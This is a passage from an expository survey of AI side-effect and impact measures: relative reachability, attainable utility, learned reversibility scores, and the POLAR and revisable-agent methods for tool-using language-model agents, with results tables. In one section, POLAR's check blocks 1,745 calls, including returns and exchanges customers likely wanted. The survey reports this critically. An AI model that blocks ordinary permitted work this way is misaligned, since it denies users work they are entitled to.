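The equivalence fails when outcomes are random, because the average of a minimum need not equal the minimum of two averages. In the cracked vase example, the agent can mend the vase with probability 0.7. If the agent has done nothing, it is in the same state as the reference agent, so relative reachability is 0. But if the next task is to have a whole vase, each agent makes its own attempt at the repair, and both succeed with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Without discounting, the task is worth 0.49 to the agent instead of 0.7, as if doing nothing had caused a loss of 0.21. In general, the loss implied by the future-task reward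 is never smaller than relative reachability with the same weights, and it can be larger when outcomes are random.

### The 2020 experiments

Besides the sushi gridworld, Krakovna and colleagues tested their method in an environment with a vase in the agent's path, in the box environment, and in two versions of the Sokoban puzzle with coins, one with two boxes and one with three. The table shows the average number of side effects per episode at the end of training, where a side effect is a broken vase or a box stuck for good.

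| Extra reward | Vase | Box | Two boxes and coins | Three boxes and coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For future tasks, calculated exactly | 0 | 0 | 0 | ran out of memory |
| For future tasks, estimated by a neural network | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reward for returning to the start helped only with the vase, because the other tasks required irreversible steps. The exact future-task reward prevented all the damage wherever it was feasible to compute. With the neural network, the agent still left about a quarter of the boxes stuck in the two-box puzzle and a third in the three-box puzzle. Adding the reference agent changed none of these numbers.

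The researchers could also now set β without a hidden measure of what the designer wanted. They chose the highest value that still let the agent earn its full reward on the task, or at least 90% of it with the neural network.

These results support counting many states instead of one. They offer no evidence about how to weight those states, because none of the gridworlds contained a loss that mattered more than its share of states. Krakovna and colleagues left learning the task distribution from human feedback for later work.

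### Whose values set the weights

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure the rewards an agent can obtain instead of the states it can reach. For each of a set of reward functions, they calculate the *attainable utility*, which is the most reward the agent could collect if it pursued only that function. The penalty is the average change in attainable utility from the comparison state to the current state, with gains counting as much as losses. Reachability is the special case with one reward function per state, which gives a reward of 1 for reaching that state once. Turner and colleagues found that even randomly generated reward functions, which contain no information about what the designer wants, made an agent cautious but still effective. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) points out that the original method requires the best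 attainable value for every function, has no principled way to set the size of the penalty, and gives no guarantee about how often the agent does harm. Its method accepts any kind of score in place of those values and adjusts the size of the penalty as the agent runs, which yields a guarantee on the long-run rate of bad outcomes.

The success of random reward functions suggests that a designer might not need to specify human values at all. Avoiding that task was much of the appeal of reachability. Krakovna said on AXRP that human values are complicated, and that a general rule such as having a low impact might be easier to capture. Weighting the states requires the designer to specify values again.

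Armstrong argues that human preferences can't be left out when deciding which lost states count. A robot with a bucket of water in its way can't play safe by always going around it, because a robot that avoids every action somebody might find irreversible does nothing. Only human preferences distinguish a case where it should kick the bucket, because the kick is useful and nobody cares about the water, from one where it should leave the bucket alone, because the water comes from the last bath of somebody's late husband.

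Replying in the comments, Turner rejects Armstrong's framing of the problem. Turner says attainable utility is meant to stop an agent from taking away people's power to get what they want, not to work out which changes to the world people mind. Whether the measure penalizes a shift in some molecules doesn't matter for protecting that power. Turner's post *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* adds that talk of side effects presupposes a goal and a way of dividing the world into separate effects.

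Krakovna answered that molecules were a distraction. If two buckets differ only in what they mean to somebody, a measure with no information about preferences must give both the same penalty. This seems right, and it settles the case of the bathwater. It doesn't refute Turner, because Krakovna and Turner want different things from the measure. A penalty could keep an agent from seizing power and still let it spill the bathwater.

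Equal weights don't avoid the problem either, because the penalty then depends on how finely the modeller happens to divide the states. Suppose a model has one state for a whole vase and one for a broken vase, so that breaking it gives a relative reachability penalty of 1/2. A second model distinguishes ten directions the whole vase can face, which the agent can change freely. Breaking the vase then loses 10 of 11 states, a penalty of 0.91. A third model has one state for the whole vase but ten for arrangements of the pieces, which the agent can also change freely. Breaking the vase then loses 1 of 11 states, a penalty of 0.09. A designer who sets weights explicitly can keep the penalty at 1/2 by dividing each original state's weight among the states that replace it.

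A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* says relative reachability makes it clear that a count of states means little unless people's values already shape which states are listed.

Other ways of counting everything equally have the same defect. Naiff and Goel relay the example of an AI system whose actions slightly disturb the Earth's motion, so that after a billion years the planets are far from where they would have been. If impact is measured by the mass displaced, killing everyone on Earth would be trivial by comparison. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* describes a chemical plant where an agent incurs a penalty for each kilogram of waste. The agent may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of oxygen. Changing the size of the penalty doesn't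 help, because a large penalty shuts the plant down and a small one doesn't change which reaction the agent chooses.

The remaining disagreement is over how much a designer has to know about people's values. Krakovna accepts a measure that needs some of this information, as long as it needs less than teaching an agent everything people want. The reply to Armstrong uses two numbers. A smaller β lets the robot kick the bucket, whatever is in it, if there is a fire at the far end of the pool, while a larger weight on the states that contain the water protects the bucket if the water is valuable. Some of the information about values may already be in the starting state. Somebody probably looks after a vase that has stayed whole for years in a busy house, and *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* cites a method that learns what people care about by assuming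 they have already arranged the world to suit themselves.

Naiff and Goel give further reasons to think the weights are easier to learn than people's full values. People who disagree about whether a change is good may still agree that it is big. Overestimating a loss is also fairly harmless, since it only makes the agent more cautious than it needs to be. To combine several people's views, they suggest counting an act as high-impact if it is high-impact for anyone. For weights, this would mean giving each state the highest weight that any person assigns to it. In one household, this might protect little besides the bathwater and the museum piece. But in a city of a million people, somebody may treasure almost anything, which would leave the robot doing nothing again.

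## Computing and learning the two quantities

Both definitions require computing reachabilities, whatever weights a designer chooses, but they need very different numbers of them. A model with 10,000 states, for example, is only slightly larger than one with thirteen vases, which has 8,192.

If the comparison state is always the start, the return-to-start definition needs only the reachability of the start from every state. In an environment with 10,000 states, this is a single value function, a list of 10,000 numbers. Relative reachability needs the reachability of every state from every other, which takes 10,000 value functions.

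| Quantity | Value functions | Numbers to store |
|---|---|---|
| Return to a fixed start | 1 | 10,000 |
| Return to a comparison state that changes at each of 20 steps | up to 20 | up to 200,000 |
| Relative reachability over 100 chosen states | 100 | 1 million |
| Relative reachability over all states | 10,000 | 100 million |

The return-to-start definition loses most of its advantage if the comparison state is the one the agent would have reached by doing nothing at the last step. Any state can then be the comparison state, so the agent may need all 10,000 value functions.

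In a deterministic model, comparing two states takes much less computation than building the full table. One search forward from the current state finds every state the agent can reach and the number of steps to each, and a second search does the same from the comparison state. These two searches are enough to compute the relative reachability between the two states. A learning agent needs the full table when it must know the penalty in every state it might visit. If outcomes are random, even one comparison requires a value function for each target, because the best policy for reaching one state may be useless for reaching another.

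Turner and colleagues describe the naive calculation as quadratic in the number of states, and Krakovna and colleagues write that the exact measure isn't tractable beyond gridworlds. With a hundred vases there are about 10³⁰ states, so even the single list is out of reach and both definitions need approximations. (All these counts assume a known model. For an agent that is unsure of its model, finding a safe way to explore is NP-hard in general, as described earlier.)

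### Filling in the table from experience

In their 2019 gridworld experiments, Krakovna and colleagues built the table while the agent played. At first each state counts as reachable only from itself. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, the program looks for every state x from which s is already known to be reachable, and every state y already known to be reachable from s′. It then knows a route from x to y through the new step. If that route is shorter than the best one so far, the entry becomes

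R(x;y) = R(x;s) · g · R(s′;y)

Suppose one run began with the first vase already broken, and the agent broke the second, so the program has recorded that state 4 is one step from state 2. A later run begins with both vases intact, and the agent breaks the first, moving from state 1 to state 2. The program now records g for getting from state 1 to state 2 and g² for getting from state 1 to state 4, although the agent has never gone from state 1 to state 4.

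This *shortest-path update* assumes a deterministic environment. If the agent mends the cracked vase once, the program records a reachability of 0.99 at g = 0.99, as if the repair always worked. The true value is 0.7 × 0.99, or 0.693. Later failures don't correct the error, because the update only raises entries.

Missing entries cause errors too. An unreachability penalty is too high until the agent finds the way back. A relative reachability penalty can also be too low, because losing a state adds nothing to the penalty if the program never found a route to that state from the comparison state.

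### Learning from the order of events

Grinsztajn and colleagues use a neural network instead of a table. They train it to predict which of two events came first, and use its predictions as a sign of whether the agent can go back.

A program takes two observations from the same run, no more than a set number of steps apart, and puts them in random order. A neural network encodes each one and learns to output the probability that the first one shown came earlier. The recording contains the true order, so nobody has to label the data. After training, the program gives the network the observations from before and after an action, in that order. If the output is above a threshold, such as 0.9, the program treats the action as irreversible.

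Ferret (2021), in *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, explains why this works by comparing a glass with a rubber ball. A glass that falls off a table is always on the table before it is in pieces on the floor. A ball bounces back up, so in a random pair of moments it is high before low about as often as low before high. The network can learn to predict the order of the two moments with near certainty for the glass, but for the ball it can do no better than a probability of 0.5.

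The result can serve as a penalty for steps that look irreversible, or as a filter that rejects such actions before the agent takes them. The filter has to work before the action's outcome is known, so a second network learns to predict the first network's output from the current state and the proposed action.

### What the score proves

Let φ̄(s,a) be the probability that s comes after the state that action a leads to, when a program picks one occurrence of each at random from the same run. Let φ_π(s,a) be the probability that an agent following policy π returns to s after taking a. Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that

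φ̄(s,a) ≥ φ_π(s,a) / 2

So the agent's chance of returning is at most twice the score. If the score is 0.05, this policy returns at most 10% of the time. An action that the policy always undoes has a score of at least 0.5, so a filter with a threshold below 0.5 would never reject it if the scores were exact.

A high score doesn't prove that an action can be undone. Suppose every run starts outside a house whose door opens one time in ten and otherwise jams for good. Once inside, the agent steps out again only one time in a hundred. In almost every run that contains both situations, being inside comes after being outside, so stepping out has a score of about 0.99. But an agent that steps out has only a 10% chance of getting back in.

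A low score also doesn't prove that there is no way back, because it describes only the policy that produced the runs. A robot that always walks from the hall to the kitchen and then switches off produces the same data as one that passes through a one-way door. Grinsztajn and colleagues point out this risk, and to reduce it they rely on the agent's policy changing as it learns and on a training bonus that keeps its choices from becoming too predictable.

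They also prove a bound that covers all policies. If π takes every available action with probability at least ρ in every state, then

φ̄(s,a) ≥ (ρᴷ / 2) · φ_K(s,a)

where φ_K is the best chance of returning within K steps, counting the action itself. With four equally likely moves, an action that the agent can certainly undo with one more move has a score of at least 1/32. For the Sokoban push that takes 17 moves to undo, the guaranteed minimum is about 7 in a trillion. No practical amount of data could distinguish that from zero, so the bound is useful only for short ways back.

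Both bounds concern exact probabilities over whole runs, but a trained network only estimates them. In Sokoban, the network also learned from pairs at most 15 steps apart, so no training pair could show the 17-move push being undone. Within that window, the push's exact score is 0, the same as for a box that is permanently stuck. The network may still have learned something about such pushes from similar positions, and Grinsztajn and colleagues report the same performance with windows of up to 120 steps.

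*Learning to Undo* criticizes the method for depending on the agent's own policy and replaces the network with a count. After each action, the program waits K steps, records whether the agent came back, and updates a running average. This is simpler, but it still measures how often the agent returns rather than whether it could, so it would also give the wrong result for the robot that always stops in the kitchen.

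The paper's tests give little support to the count. In a gridworld with a cliff, agents penalized only for low reversibility fell 2.38 times per episode, compared with 2.21 for ordinary learning. Falls dropped to 0.004 per episode when the program could return the agent to its position before a bad step. But this required a simulator that could undo steps, so the result provides little evidence about environments where some steps are final.

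### The experiments of 2021

Grinsztajn and colleagues tested their method in Turf, a 10 × 10 grid where grass turns brown if the agent walks on it and a stone path offers a harmless route to the goal. An ordinary agent walked across the grass, while an agent trained with the penalty learned to keep to the path. An agent with a filter trained on random movements and a threshold of 0.2 spoiled no grass throughout training, though it learned more slowly. With a threshold above 0.4, it could no longer reach the goal.

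In Cartpole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on it. The researchers raised the usual limit of 200 steps to 50,000 and called this version Cartpole+. Two standard learning methods lasted at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps. An agent that chose its moves at random but used the filter, set to 0.4, lasted all 50,000, even though the filter had learned from random runs that averaged 20 steps.

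These two tests suit the method unusually well, because keeping the pole recoverable is the whole task in Cartpole, and the agent never needs to do anything irreversible in Turf. Sokoban is harder. Ferret estimates that about half of its levels require at least one irreversible push, while only about 1% of all actions are irreversible. The researchers used the penalty there instead of the filter, and the agent learned to solve virtually all of a set of 1,000 levels, so it had learned to make irreversible pushes when a level required them.

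Another test shows how much the threshold matters when outcomes are random. An agent moves at random near a cliff, and at each step the wind may push it towards the edge. The table gives the average number of steps it survived, out of a maximum of 250.

| Chance of a push from the wind | Threshold 0 (no filter) | Threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
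| 0.1 | 29 | 56 | 80 | 249 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 25 | 152 | 250 |

A filter threshold of 0.2 is perfectly safe in still air, so a designer who tuned it on a calm day would have no warning that it is almost useless in wind.

### Why the order doesn't give the size of the loss

The order of events can show that a broken vase doesn't mend itself, but not how many states the agent loses when the vase breaks. With a hundred vases, breaking the first and breaking the last are both one-way events, so the network's confidence should be the same for both. But the first adds 1/2 to relative reachability, and the last adds about 8 × 10⁻³¹.

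A network can learn from recordings whether an action is reversible by comparing two situations that both occurred. The recordings don't contain enough information to determine the size of the reachable set, which also depends on states the agent could have visited but never did. Breaking the first of a hundred vases removes 2⁹⁹ states from that set, while a recording of a million steps contains at most about a million states.

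Krakovna and colleagues suggest replacing the full set of states with some representative states and training a separate policy to reach each one. In a deterministic model without discounting, each state is either lost or not, so a random sample of m states estimates relative reachability with a standard error of at most 1/(2√m), or 0.05 for 100 states, however many states the model contains. Like the samples of ten states discussed earlier, a sample of 100 is enough to detect the first broken vase but usually not the tenth.

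The estimate's accuracy depends on which states are sampled and how well the policies are trained. An agent that sees the world through a camera can't sample at random from all possible states, and if it samples from those it has already seen, it misses the ones it hasn't discovered. A badly trained policy also makes a reachable state look unreachable.

### One reward in place of all the states

Turner and colleagues use even less information in their experiments with SafeLife, a game with billions of states. The agent first moves at random for 100,000 steps. A network then learns to compress each observation into a single number from which it can roughly reconstruct the original. That number becomes an auxiliary reward, unrelated to the agent's task. Over the next million steps, another network learns how much of this reward the agent could collect after each action. For the rest of training,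 the agent receives a penalty whenever an action raises or lowers that amount compared with doing nothing.

The two SafeLife results given earlier came from tasks without random events. In a task where new cells appear at random, the agent caused 39% of the side effects caused by an agent trained without the penalty and earned 11% more reward. In a static task with more patterns to damage, it caused 63% of the side effects and earned less reward.

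The researchers expected more auxiliary rewards to help, as they had in small gridworlds. They tried two, four and eight, but the results with four and eight didn't match this expectation. Rewards based on more complicated summaries of the screen were harder to learn, which may have made the penalty less accurate.

This is a practical way to make an agent careful, but it doesn't estimate the reachable set. A change in one auxiliary reward shows that something has shifted, but not how many states the agent lost. The side-effect score in these tests measured damage to green cells, so a low score doesn't show how many states remained reachable either.

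### What tool-using agents check

Recent work on agents that book flights or send emails is mostly about whether a particular action can be undone. Kang and colleagues tested POLAR, which looks for a way back before it lets an agent change anything. It relies on a list of how the agent's tools can undo one another, written by hand for each kind of business.

| Entry in the list | Example | Score |
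|---|---|---|
| Another tool undoes the action exactly | none in the airline list | up to 1 |
| The same tool can undo it under some condition | changing the number of bags | up to 1 |
| Another call makes up for it at a cost | changing flights and paying the difference | reduced by the cost |
| The action uses something up | spending a single-use certificate | 0 |
| The action has an effect outside the system | emailing a certificate | 0 |

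When the agent proposes one or more calls, POLAR works backward from the last, looking for an entry that would undo each one. It checks any conditions against the current database. This produces a candidate sequence of inverse calls, whose score is the lowest score among its steps.

The score isn't the probability of getting back. If each of ten steps worked independently with probability 0.9, the whole sequence would succeed 35% of the time, but POLAR would score it 0.9. POLAR also doesn't test the sequence by carrying it out, which Waghmare and Sufi did with files and databases.

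Kang and colleagues tested six mostly small language models as customer service agents for a simulated airline, shop and telephone company, with 150 attempted runs for each combination of model and company. POLAR raised the average task reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, in 8 of the 18 combinations. For Qwen3-8B, the reward rose from 0.351 to 0.462 at the airline but fell from 0.213 to 0.113 at the shop. The two models that did best without POLAR did worse with it at both the airline and the shop, so it is doubtful that this version would help stronger agents.

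It isn't clear that the search for a way back produced POLAR's gains, because a variant that blocked nearly every change did about as well. That variant accepted only exact inverses, and the airline list has none. It raised the reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 in a separate set of runs with the full list.

POLAR blocked 1,745 calls, including 910 because it found no complete way back and 833 because the call had an outside effect. At the shop, many of these were returns and exchanges that customers may well have wanted. Nobody labelled the blocked calls as harmful or harmless, and the researchers say that task reward doesn't measure prevented harm.

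### When the user changes their mind

In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) study what an agent should do if the user changes the instructions partway through a task. They sort actions into four classes: those that leave the world unchanged, such as reading a file; those with an exact inverse, such as creating a file; those the agent can compensate for, such as booking a ticket that it can cancel for a fee; and those nobody can undo or compensate for, such as a settled payment. A task's *reversibility ratio* is the share of its tools in the first two classes.

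When new instructions arrive, their method finds the earliest action from the last two classes that conflicts with the instructions. It keeps the work before that point, undoes or compensates for what came after, and replans the rest. For example, if the agent has already sent a proposal for an indoor dinner and the user now wants a barbecue, the agent keeps its venue research and sends a correction.

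The researchers tested this on three simulated office tasks of 12 to 15 steps, using the language model DeepSeek-V3. They ran each method 144 times, and a separate copy of the same model scored the results from 1 to 5.

| Response to the new instructions | Quality | Steps of work thrown away |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 1.99 | 0 |
| Add them to the task and carry on | 2.78 | 0 |
| Go back to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 |
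| Undo everything and start again | 3.17 | 11.41 |
| Know them from the start | 3.79 | 0 |

Going back to the earliest conflict therefore gave about the same quality as a complete restart and wasted far less work. Its advantage over carrying on is less certain, because carrying on scored as high or higher at three of the four levels of reversibility ratio.

Zhai and colleagues write that irreversible actions permanently reduce the set of outcomes an agent can reach, which is close to the reachable-set definition, but they don't measure that reduction. They classify actions by whether the agent can undo them, and they compute their ratio by counting tools. A tool that sends a thank-you note and a tool that deletes the only copy of a customer's records lower the ratio equally, even if the agent never uses either.

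POLAR doesn't measure the loss of other states either. If its inverse sequence were certain to restore the exact earlier state, the bounds proved above would guarantee that nothing else was lost. But POLAR also accepts sequences that leave the customer short by the amount of a fee, and the customer may have needed that money for something else. Among the calls it rejects, it gives the same score of 0 to sending an email and to an action that rules out everything the customer might want next.

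A tester could measure such losses using revisions like those in Zhai and colleagues' tests. The tester could list twenty changes a user might request, and check which of them the agent could satisfy before and after sending the invitations. If it could satisfy eighteen before and only eleven of those afterwards, sending the invitations has a loss of 7/20. This is relative reachability with equal weight on each of the twenty requests, and it doesn't require listing every state of the world.
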